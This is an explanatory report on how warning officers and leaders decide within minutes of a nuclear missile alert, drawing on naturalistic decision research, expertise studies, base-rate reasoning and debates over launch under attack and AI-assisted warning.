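# Expert decision-making under acute stress and deadlines of minutes: what the research implies for nuclear alerts

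## What must be decided in the minutes after a missile warning, and by whom?

Nuclear early warning means detecting missile launches and judging whether they are an attack. The United States and Russia both run warning systems and keep nuclear missiles ready to fire at short notice. According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine closer to shore might arrive in half that time. A country that wants to strike back before the warheads land has to do everything within that flight time, from detecting the launch to firing its own missiles.

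Warning officers in military crews judge whether sensor reports show a real missile attack, and the leader decides whether to order nuclear use. In the United States, the leader is the president, who needs nobody's approval and can give the order even if every adviser objects. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this sole authority to a 1948 National Security Council policy.

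Officers and leaders would both probably face acute stress and time pressure. Acute stress is the bodily and mental reaction to a threat that a person judges serious, and it lasts minutes to hours. Time pressure means having less time than a person needs to decide in their usual way. Either can occur alone, as when a crew rushes through a drill without much fear or a president is frightened in a crisis that still leaves days to talk. Research on just one of them therefore covers only part of what happens in an alert.

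The decision window runs from when a warning reaches a person to the last moment that person's decision can take effect. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Pentagon by the Institute for Defense Analyses, calls a window of hours or a few days "constrained" and one of minutes "highly constrained". This report covers highly constrained windows.

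### From satellite to president

US satellites carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it lights. Ground stations process the data and send them to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs US nuclear forces; and to the Pentagon's command centre. At this point the crews at these centres rely almost entirely on machine output, meaning anything a computer system reports to the decision-maker, from a sensor alarm to an AI system's assessment or recommendation. The crews at NORAD and Strategic Command give their commanders an initial statement of how confident they are that an attack is under way.

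What happens next depends on that confidence, on other intelligence and on whether the country is already in a crisis. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, described to Knight-Boyle a conference call in which advisers try to confirm what the sensors show. More senior people join, and eventually, if necessary, so does the president. If the screens showed a massive attack, Strategic Command or the duty officer at the Pentagon would probably bring in the president at once.

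Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, writes that during exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, notifications often failed to reach key advisers in time for the call. Sometimes none joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. Blair, a former missile launch officer, was a leading critic of the launch procedure.

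Meanwhile the missiles come into view of five ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. The radars could detect a long-range missile about 10 minutes after launch, depending on where it was launched. Under US procedure, crews are supposed to have two independent sources that work on different physical principles, here infrared and radar, before they treat a threat as credible, because a fault in one kind of sensor should not show up in the other. But Knight-Boyle points out that a president under severe time pressure might order a launch before the radars have reported anything.

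The commander of Strategic Command would then brief the president on the available strikes. A military aide carries a book of prepared options, which planners simplified after President Carter complained that it was too dense to use quickly. The president may choose one of these options, ask for something else if time allows, or wait to see whether any missiles land. To order a strike, the president reads out an identifying code. The Pentagon then sends the launch crews a message about 150 characters long, and nobody can recall the missiles after they launch.

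### How long the leader has

Estimates of the president's share of this time differ by a factor of about four. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, while Brown cites a figure of at most twelve. Both wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation.

| Interval | Published estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of a missile from Russia | around 30 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
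| Flight of a missile from a submarine near the coast | around 15 minutes | Blair |
| Launch to satellite detection | almost immediate | Knight-Boyle |
| Launch to radar detection, long-range missile | about 10 minutes | Knight-Boyle |
| Briefing of the president | as little as 30 seconds | Blair |
| President's decision | 2–3 minutes at best | Lewis |
| President's decision | 6 minutes or less in some high-threat situations | Blair |
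| President's decision | under 10 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| President's decision | at most 12 minutes | Brown |
| Sending the order | about 1 minute | Knight-Boyle |
| Firing US silo-based missiles | about 2 minutes | Brown |
| Firing US submarine missiles | 12 minutes | Brown |
| Firing US submarine missiles | about 15 minutes | Knight-Boyle |

Analysts get most estimates of the president's decision time by subtracting the time needed for detection, assessment and launch from the missile's flight time. If sending the order takes one minute and firing takes two, a 30-minute flight leaves 27 minutes for everything else, and a 15-minute flight leaves 12. How much of that remains for the president depends on how long the crews and the conference take. Lewis allots much of the half hour to establishing that an attack is under way and checking for a false alarm.

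The estimates also cover different tasks and scenarios. The Congressional Research Service's ten minutes include both the briefing and the decision, while Blair counts the briefing separately. The Japan Times (2017) reported Blair's estimate of at most ten minutes for an attack by 100 land-based missiles, and within weeks he gave six minutes or less for the more urgent cases. The numbers are compatible if read as estimates for different tasks and scenarios, but none was measured in a real attack.

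### Two judgements

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, separates the problem into two questions in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). The officer assesses whether the attack is real, and the president decides whether to order an immediate response.

Officers must judge whether the warning is real, which is a question of fact, even if nobody can be sure of the answer in time. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but almost never complete. The leader must decide whether to strike, which facts alone can't settle because it requires weighing what a strike would achieve, how many people it would kill, what the other side would do next and what would be lost by waiting. A president could believe the warning completely and still choose to wait. The leader must also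 deal with any doubt the officers could not remove, while knowing less about the system than they do. Winnefeld expects any president to lack a deep understanding of it.

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the attack is real and whether the president responds. If the warning is false and the president holds back, it is a close call. If the attack is real and the president responds, deterrence has failed but the response has worked as planned. Winnefeld considers it a disaster if a real attack goes unanswered because of doubt, or if the president orders an irrevocable launch against a false alarm.

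His scheme sorts outcomes, but a good outcome is not the same as a good decision. A decision is good if it makes sound use of what the person could know in the time available. Launching on one unconfirmed satellite report would be reckless even if the attack turned out to be real. A president might also sensibly wait because the evidence was thin, and turn out to be wrong. The distinction matters when judging past warnings. Chambers and colleagues observe that officials correctly identified every past false missile warning before it became a presidential decision about nuclear use. But that history includes no real attack, so a crew that dismissed every alarm would have had the same record.

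### Launch under attack

The short deadline comes largely from the option to launch under attack, which means ordering a nuclear strike after warning of incoming missiles but before they land. War on the Rocks dates its adoption as a US posture to 1979, when planners feared that thousands of Soviet warheads could destroy American missiles in their silos. The idea was older, since a Strategic Air Command history from 1968, published by the National Security Archive (2019), describes firing on warning as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles.

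Silos cannot move, so their missiles must launch before an attack arrives or risk destruction. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find and can fire days later. Their missiles take so long to launch that they could hardly be fired within a 15-minute warning anyway. If the United States relied on submarines alone, the president would have much less reason to decide in minutes, although an attack on Washington or the command system would still create some pressure.

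Critics argue that the option to launch on warning also affects how people behave during an alert. Blair describes officers working through checklists, generally expecting the president to authorise a response, and calls the resulting pressure "jamming" the president. He would scrap the silo missiles and end launch on warning. Winnefeld would keep both and add a choice he calls "decide under attack". The president could order a response that begins only after a few hours and cancel it if no warheads arrive, knowing that it would go ahead if he or she were killed.

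Chambers and colleagues argue for keeping the option of prompt response. Congress had asked for a study of the president's decision time, and the team interviewed 33 specialists and ran a workshop and two table-top exercises. They say Russian planners have less reason to attack US silo-based missiles if they cannot count on destroying them before they launch, and that the possibility of a fast reply makes any first strike harder to plan. They think the pressure to launch within minutes would be high only in a massive attack on US nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed. They consider such an attack extremely improbable, and even then the president could decline to launch.

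They do accept that haste raises the risk of miscalculation. Leaders might misread the situation and launch when they should not, or might fail to act in time when a strike would have helped. The team recommends preparing advisers better, making forces more survivable and getting earlier warning, while keeping the option to launch promptly. Brown records a related official concern from 2010 that, if both sides took missiles off alert, each might be tempted during a crisis to strike before the other had finished putting its missiles back on alert.

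Much of this dispute is about whether having an option pushes people towards using it, even when nobody has to. Both sides rely on testimony from insiders. Blair and Winnefeld draw on exercises whose records are not public, and Chambers and colleagues call many of their own conclusions subjective. Their reassurance about false alarms is most convincing when a warning comes in a calm period, because analysts consider the international situation when they judge whether an alarm is genuine. In a war or a tense crisis, this check would make a false alarm easier to believe.

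Less is public about other countries. American missiles could reach Russia in under 30 minutes, so Russian leaders would have similarly little time to decide. The Soviet Union worried even more than the United States about losing its leadership in a first strike, and in 1985 it deployed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliation. Brown describes command missiles in hardened silos that would fly over the damage and broadcast launch orders to the surviving force. Such a system can in principle ease the pressure on a leader, since retaliation no longer depends on deciding before the warheads land. Even less is public about Chinese procedure, and none of the estimates in the table describes it.

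### Where machines enter

Machines already detect and track possible missiles, and people interpret the results. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes current US early warning as semi-automated. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile.

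In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, announced a more ambitious project, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The Unit wants companies to build AI software that combines radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Results should appear on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The software should give each alert a confidence score and show its reasoning and data sources. The alerts may go to an analyst who has to act on them, to a person who only supervises, or straight into automated workflows.

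The project description does not mention nuclear warning, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places the project in missile defence, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. Agahi reasonably links it to nuclear decisions, since the same launches concern both. If such software did reach the warning crews, the gain in speed might be modest, because satellites already report almost at once and most of the delay lies in assessment and conferring. The larger change would be that officers judge a finished assessment with a score attached instead of separate sensor reports. Research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that should lead one to reject it, addresses whether people question such an assessment or simply follow it.

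Leaders may also get new machine outputs. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Air Force was leading work on a display to help presidents understand a nuclear crisis. Until then, presidents would have been briefed mostly by voice or video call. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, suggested in ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Nukes and AI* that AI could one day also recommend strike options. Chris McGuire, who worked on the same issues at the State Department, said that AI should be used throughout warning and communications but that a human must make the first decision to use a nuclear weapon.

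Official policy makes roughly that distinction. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a person involved in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment later that year. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a shorter statement about human control over nuclear use, which Vaddi described as a sign of shared intent rather than an agreement. Verifying that either country keeps its word would require knowing how it is building AI into its military, which Vaddi told ChinaTalk is a well-kept secret.

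The 2022 American wording is broader than the statement with China, because "informing" the president covers the warning officer's work as well as the launch order. But an officer who had thirty seconds to approve a machine's assessment would still satisfy the American wording.

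## How do experienced people decide when they have only minutes?

An officer with thirty seconds to judge an alarm cannot list every possible explanation, rate each one and choose the best. Decision researchers long treated a procedure of that kind, in which people score each option against everything that matters and take the highest total, as the standard for a good decision. Naturalistic decision research, which studies how experienced people decide in their real work rather than in laboratory tasks, began partly because that procedure was so hard to use in the field. According to Klein's *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (1997), the US Army Research Institute started funding such work in 1985, after attempts to base training and decision aids on the older approach had disappointed.

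The psychologist Gary Klein ran the company that did much of this research. He and two colleagues developed its best-known result, the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, an expert recognises a situation as typical, thinks of one workable action and, if time allows, checks it by imagining what would happen.

### The fireground study

The model came from interviews with fire officers, reported in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) wanted to study people who made decisions affecting lives and property with very little time. They interviewed 26 officers from departments in Ohio and Indianapolis, who had at least 12 years of experience and 23 on average. The officers described 32 difficult or unusual incidents, more than half of them from the previous year.

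Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and went back over it, asking at each point what the officer had seen and known, what he was trying to achieve, which other options he had considered and how a less experienced officer might have gone wrong. They avoided simply asking why he had acted, since people tend to speculate about their own motives. They counted a decision point wherever he could have done something else, even if he had not thought of it at the time and they had to suggest the alternative themselves.

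This produced 156 decision points, 78% of which the commanders had settled in under a minute. They rarely compared options, and they seldom felt that they had made a decision. The researchers had expected them to compare two options at most, and had thought that hypothesis radical. At 127 points, or 81%, the commanders recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew from that what to do. At 18 points, just under 12%, they compared options side by side, usually on a single consideration such as safety or speed. At the other 11 they had to invent a response.

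Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which took a week to contain. A storage tank had ruptured in midwinter, the flames were more than 50 feet high and there was no water on the site. The local fire chiefs had never seen a fire like it. They argued for two days and did little, then set aside the third day to plan. Much of their success came from consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

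Excluding the pumping station, commanders compared options at only 10 of 134 decision points. The contrast suggests that experienced professionals compare options when they don't recognise the situation, and that doing so may not help them much. No warning officer or leader has faced a real nuclear missile attack, so the pumping station may resemble their situation more than the routine house fires do.

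### How the model works

Someone who recognises a situation as typical learns from it which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people usually do. Klein and his colleagues had expected officers to reason from particular earlier fires, but found only three instances of this. In one, a commander saw a billboard near a burning roof, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. The officers had been to so many similar fires that most of their memories had merged into general types.

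A fire in a four-storey apartment building shows the steps. The commander arrived expecting burning rubbish in the basement and saw no smoke at the front. At the back he found flames climbing a laundry chute. He recognised a vertical-shaft fire that had only just started. His goal was to put it out, and the cue that mattered was how far up the chute it had climbed. He expected his crews to get above it in time. The usual action was to attack from above, so he sent hoses to the first and second floors without ever weighing this against evacuating the building.

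Then the crews reported that the fire had already passed them. In the model's second variant, the person must diagnose the situation before acting, either because it was unclear from the start or because events have contradicted an expectation. People often do this by building a story that would explain the evidence. The commander returned to the front, saw smoke coming from under the roof, and pictured the fire reaching the fourth floor, hitting the ceiling and spreading along the hall.

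He now recognised a different kind of fire. The goal became getting people out, and the front stairs, which had hardly mattered before, became the main escape route. He expected the fire to spread too fast for the crew he had, so he called for a second unit and switched his firefighters to a room-by-room search. Everyone got out, although the fire gutted the building (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993, *Decision Making in Action*).

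Both of his responses were standard ones. In the model's third variant, the person is unsure about the action itself, so they imagine carrying it out. If it works in their imagination, they go ahead. If it nearly works, they adjust it, and if it fails, they turn to the next most typical action.

Another commander in the fireground study did this while rescuing a woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, barely conscious, from the supports of a sign. He thought of the standard harness, imagined turning her over to fit it, and realized that this would endanger her and his crew. He next considered a rescue strap, but it posed the same danger. He looked for another way to use the strap but found none simple enough. Finally he thought of a ladder belt, which fastens from behind with one buckle. He considered the four ideas one after another in less than a minute.

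In his imagined test, however, the commander overlooked that the woman was too slender for a ladder belt, which is made for firefighters in thick coats. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised afterwards that a plain rope would have been better.

The diagnostic variant matters most for a warning officer, whose job is to judge what the sensors are showing. The fireground times are therefore a poor guide to how fast officers can work. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates cover only the choice of action, not the time a commander spent sizing up the fire, which was often the most important part. A leader would rely more on the third variant, but would have to imagine a nuclear exchange, which nobody has seen.

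### Tests beyond the fireground

The closest test to a warning officer's work comes from the US Navy. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) studied anti-air warfare officers aboard a cruiser, who use radar and other machine outputs to judge whether an approaching aircraft is a threat. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) report the results in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*. They were designing displays for a Navy programme set up after two disasters, in one of which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner.

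The analysts found 183 decisions in 14 real incidents. Of these decisions, 103 were about what was happening. The officers made about 87% of those judgements by matching features of the situation to ones they knew, and the other 13% by building a story. The remaining 80 decisions were about what to do, and the officers compared several options in only 5% of them.

Only 20 of those 80 actions were meant to settle the incident. The officers used the rest to gather information, manage their resources or move to a better position. A ship's captain can often act on a first impression, watch how the aircraft responds and think again. Warning officers have some of the same freedom to reconsider while they wait for data from another sensor, but a president who has ordered a launch does not.

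Wildfire commanders relied on recognition less. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, interviewed 17 of them about 110 decision points, partly while the fire was still burning. These commanders typically took between five minutes and an hour to decide, and had to work through a large organisation. They relied on recognition to understand the situation and choose an action at 51% of the points, and compared possible actions at 45%. They compared actions more often over organisational matters, such as staffing and negotiations with other teams, than over fighting the fire (61% against 38%). The conference call before a presidential decision also brings together people with different responsibilities, but with far less time.

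Klein and colleagues bring the firefighting results together with studies of tank crews and engineers.

| People studied | Decision points | Share settled by recognition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireground commanders, first study | 156 | 80% | Klein and colleagues |
| Fireground commanders, second study, experts | 48 | 58% | Klein and colleagues |
| Fireground commanders, second study, novices | 33 | 46% | Klein and colleagues |
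| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% | Taynor and colleagues |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% | Klein and colleagues |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% | Klein and colleagues |
| Naval officers choosing an action | 80 | 95% | Hutchins and colleagues |

These shares are not strictly comparable. The first fireground study included trivial decisions, while the second counted only non-routine ones, which probably explains much of the drop from 80% to 58%. The gap between experts and novices is in the direction the model predicts, but with so few decision points it could easily be chance. The engineers relied on recognition for most of their difficult decisions even though they were under no time pressure. Experience seems to make recognition possible, and a short deadline then makes it harder to decide any other way.

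Chess allows a more direct test, because researchers can compare fast games with slow ones. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall did this in 1988 and found that having less time did little harm to strong players' moves. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* describes a top grandmaster who played about six other grandmasters at once, with little time to think ahead in any one game. He played only slightly below his usual tournament strength.

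However, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that the more skilled player's advantage shrank as time limits got shorter. If strong players relied on recognition alone, shorter time limits should have harmed their play less than that of their weaker opponents.

### Is the first idea a good one?

The model's most important claim, according to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Gary Klein's website, is that experienced people can think of a plausible option first. Otherwise, people who stopped at the first workable idea would often choose a bad one.

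In 1995 Klein and three colleagues tested the claim with 16 skilled chess players. Each player thought aloud while searching for a good move in four difficult positions, and the researchers noted the first move mentioned for each position. Grandmasters had already awarded points to the moves they thought playable. Only 20 of the 124 legal moves had earned points, so a player choosing at random would have named a playable move about one time in six. Klein reports that 41 of the 64 first moves, nearly two in three, were playable.

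In *Take the First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) found a similar pattern in handball. They showed players video scenes, froze the picture and asked what the player with the ball should do. The options they thought of early were better on average than those they thought of later.

Both experiments support the claim that experts' first ideas are much better than chance. Still, 23 of the 64 first chess moves earned no points. A chess player can examine a move before touching a piece, and the model allows for the same check. A president with two or three minutes to decide might not have time for that check.

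### Objections and replies

Most of the evidence consists of people's accounts of their own thinking, often given months after the event. Klein and colleagues acknowledged this limitation from the start and offered the fireground interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm proof. As a precaution, interviewers looked first for signs that the officer had compared options, and considered other explanations only if they found none. They also pressed officers about alternatives they might have considered, and the officers did not change their accounts.

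In the wildfire study, Taynor and her colleagues found no significant difference between interviews held during the fire and those held three or five months later. Instant recognition followed by automatic action was, if anything, more common in the interviews at the fire (38% against 23%), so the passage of time probably did not create the pattern. Klein also cites other researchers' work that relied less on memory, including videotapes of airline crews handling emergencies in a simulator.

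People might still compare options without being aware of it. Klein replies that a full comparison is unlikely in under a minute, and that anyone who believes people make one unconsciously has to show that it happens. That is a fair point, but interviews can't settle whether people do this.

The fireground researchers' counting method is a more practical problem. They included decision points where they had supplied the alternative themselves. An officer who had never thought of an alternative could not have compared it with anything, so the more of these points they included, the higher the share of decisions classed as recognition. They also did not formally check whether different coders would classify a decision the same way. Taynor and her colleagues later did so on a sample of 18 decision points, and their coders agreed on 94% of the judgements about how people chose an action and 89%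 of those about how they understood the situation.

None of these percentages shows that the decisions were right. The fireground researchers studied how officers decided and did not score the results, although they noticed some errors. Naturalistic researchers often treat what experts do as the standard, because many real tasks have no agreed correct answer. This is reasonable for fire officers who have seen hundreds of fires and learned how each one turned out. The case for it is much weaker for a nuclear alert, because nobody has had that kind of practice.

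Klein considers recognition suitable when time is short, conditions keep changing and the decision-maker is experienced. He thinks comparing options makes more sense for people who are new to a task, must find the best answer, have to justify it to others or need to settle a disagreement. A leader in a nuclear alert has a short deadline, which favors recognition, but also meets most of the conditions that favor comparison. Klein doubts that formal comparison would help inexperienced people in such settings, since they usually lack the time and are likely to make mistakes. In the 1993 book he also warns that relying on recognition to anticipate an enemy's worst move can lead to "tunnel vision and self-deception".

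The most serious danger is that someone recognises the wrong thing and acts on it immediately. Klein's main answer is that experts notice when events stop matching their expectations. One of the fireground officers led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the room was strangely hot and quiet. He did not know what was wrong but ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon after. The source had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, while the researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit the usual pattern.

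When an expectation is violated, people learn that their explanation is wrong, but they still have to find the right one. In 1973 Israeli fighters brought down a Libyan airliner that had strayed over the Sinai, killing 108 people. The Israeli general in charge had been willing to believe that it was a lost passenger plane until it seemed to prepare to land and then turned away to the west. He couldn't imagine why an innocent pilot would do that, so he concluded that the flight was hostile. Klein and colleagues find it hard to name a better way of deciding, even in hindsight. Yet the general noticed the mismatch, as an expert should under the model, and then abandoned a correct reading for a wrong one on weak evidence, his own failure to think of an innocent explanation.

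People can also explain the mismatch away. In *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, Klein (1995) reviewed 25 poor decisions from his company's research and found that inexperience was by far the most common cause. Some came from a lack of timely information. In others, the decision-maker had all the necessary information but found a reason to dismiss each warning sign.

In a missile alert, crews can check one clear expectation, which is that ground radars will detect the missiles reported by satellite once they come into view. If the radars show nothing by then, crews have good reason to doubt the satellite report. A president who ordered a launch earlier would be acting without that check.

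## Can anyone become expert in an attack that has never happened?

Warning officers can learn from real missile launches much as fire officers learn from fires, but they cannot learn from a real nuclear attack. How far to trust an officer's or a leader's intuition in an alert therefore depends on which judgement they are making.

### When intuition deserves trust

Klein worked out the conditions with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions turned out to be wrong. The two expected to disagree about experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they report that they agreed most of the time.

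Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition, as Klein's own model does. Recognition works only if the environment offers valid cues, signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. Learning those cues takes long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Nurses who care for critically ill newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders don't meet both, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it. People can still develop skill when outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but gets better at choosing bets. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same class as poker, so a nuclear attack might also have telltale signs, but nobody has had the chance to learn them.

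In *Competence in experts* (1992), Shanteau argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. According to Kahneman and Klein, his review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It also found that experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Expertise tended to form where outcomes were predictable, people had plenty of practice and good feedback, and the thing they were judging did not change.

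Nurses, doctors and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think most professionals have it. Even weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right, predict temperature and rain better than hail. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that differences between forecasting tasks were much greater than differences between forecasters.

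Missile warning seems to divide in the same way. Identifying a rocket by its heat resembles photo interpretation, while judging whether a foreign government has decided to start a nuclear war is closer to intelligence analysis. An officer's years of service are good evidence of skill only in the tasks the officer did during those years.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if people get plenty of accurate feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands before predicting the disease, and his predictions always came true because he was infecting the patients.

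Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the setting in which people learn with the one in which they use what they have learned. They call the environment kind if the two settings match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. For example, a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have done, and so cannot learn from experience what a low score means. People tend to assume that the two settings match, and even someone who knows that cases are missing may have no clear way to correct for them.

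By this standard, an officer learns to recognise launches in a fairly kind environment, but the environment for learning to recognise a nuclear attack is wicked because the officer has no real attacks to learn from.

### What warning crews get to practise

After two false alarms in June 1980, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the warning system. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted the conference calls in which officers assessed what the sensors had picked up. Theirs is still the most detailed public count, although it is more than 40 years old.

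| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference, with more senior officials | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference, with the president | 0 | 0 |

Crews today may see far more launches. General James Dickinson, then head of US Space Command, said the US military had tracked more than 11,000 since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Aviation Week's *Spacecom*. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* notes that the satellites also detect thousands of other hot events every year, including explosions, fires and plane crashes. Officers therefore have many chances to learn how a missile differs from other sources of heat.

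Their feedback is good too, because a missile's path soon shows where it is going. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them seemed to threaten an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east, according to a White House note published by the National Security Archive.

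Regional wars have given US warning crews more practice with large attacks. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones at Israel. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* describes US crews of about six people working on each track, with a second experienced operator confirming what the first had seen. After their shifts, they learned from news reports how the attack had turned out.

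Crews get much less practice with faults inside the warning system. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, and nobody kept records of such events before June 1980. At that rate, an officer could finish a whole posting without seeing one on shift. Feedback could also be slow. After a false alarm in November 1979, a review board similar to an air-accident inquiry spent four months investigating the cause, according to a NORAD report published by the National Security Archive.

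A leader has even less to learn from. A president might face the decision once, and would learn the result too late to use it. Long experience of politics and foreign crises could still make a president feel prepared. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals often have to make judgements outside their real skills, and that neither they nor observers can easily tell where those skills end.

### Why the same alarm can mean 1% or 91%

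Even perfect skill at reading sensors would not be enough to tell whether an alarm is real. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system raises the alarm in 99% of real attacks and has a 0.1% chance of raising it when there is no attack. The probability that an alarm from this system is real also depends on the base rate, meaning how likely an attack was before the alarm.

In a calm period, the chance of an attack on any one occasion might be 1 in 100,000. Out of 10 million occasions, 100 would be real attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

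In a grave crisis, the chance of a real attack might be 1 in 100. Out of 10,000 occasions, 100 would be real attacks, and the system would again detect 99. It would raise only about 10 false alarms, so 99 of 109 alarms, or about 91%, would be real.

In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, the chance afterwards is

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)).

The last two columns of the table show what a second sensor would add, by the same method, if it were as accurate as the first and failed independently of it.

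| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | After both sensors raise the alarm | If the second sensor detects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

With one sensor, the officer's screen could look exactly the same in the first row and the last. The two cases differ in what the officer knows about the world outside. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that low tensions in November 1979 made people somewhat sceptical of the warning from the start. When Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq in January 2020, a US warning squadron had reason to believe what it saw. Its crews had made Iran their top priority months earlier, and the United States had just killed the Iranian general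 Qassem Soleimani, according to Air Force Times' *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021).

Somebody has to estimate the base rate, which means judging another government's intentions. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasts essentially worthless, but they are less pessimistic about short-term ones, where intelligence analysts may get ample feedback. Even an analyst who is good at predicting troop movements or missile tests has never had feedback on predicting a nuclear first strike. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a warning in 1983, reasoned partly that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, which was also a belief about an enemy's plans that he could not have tested.

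A second sensor greatly reduces this dependence. In the example, it raises the probability that a calm-period alarm is real from 1% to 91%. That gain disappears if both reports share a fault. The false alarm of November 1979 began when a technician mistakenly put a training tape of a large Soviet attack into a NORAD computer, which sent the data across the nuclear command network. However many screens showed that attack, they would have counted as one piece of evidence because they all repeated the same data. The radars were a separate source, and they detected no attack.

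### Can exercises or fault-finding fill the gap?

Exercises can show crews events that have never happened. Hogarth and his colleagues recommend a similar method, which they call simulated experience. In their experiments, people watched a long series of outcomes from a random process and then estimated probabilities quite well on problems that people usually get wrong.

Warning crews also seem to have improved between Iran's two attacks on Israel in 2024. After the April attack, they built simulations from its data, and in October they faced about 200 missiles. A division chief quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Even Better'* said that both the data and the warning times were better the second time. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre 2026), an article published by the US Space Force, reports that processing time fell by more than 38%. The crews also had new software and procedures, so it is hard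 to say how much of the improvement came from practice.

In both cases, the designers knew what they were simulating. Hogarth and his colleagues could specify the chances exactly, and the Space Force had recorded a real attack by the same country six months earlier. Designers of a nuclear war exercise have to guess how the enemy would begin, and they have no real attack to check the guess against. The exercise may also teach crews the wrong base rate if every training alarm turns out to be an attack, because nearly all alarms on duty have been false.

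Others might reply that officers don't need to be experts in nuclear attacks as long as they are good at finding faults. The false alarms of June 1980 support this view. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, different command posts were receiving very different indications, and the reported launches followed no sensible pattern. Only the last of these reasons required any idea of what a real attack would look like.

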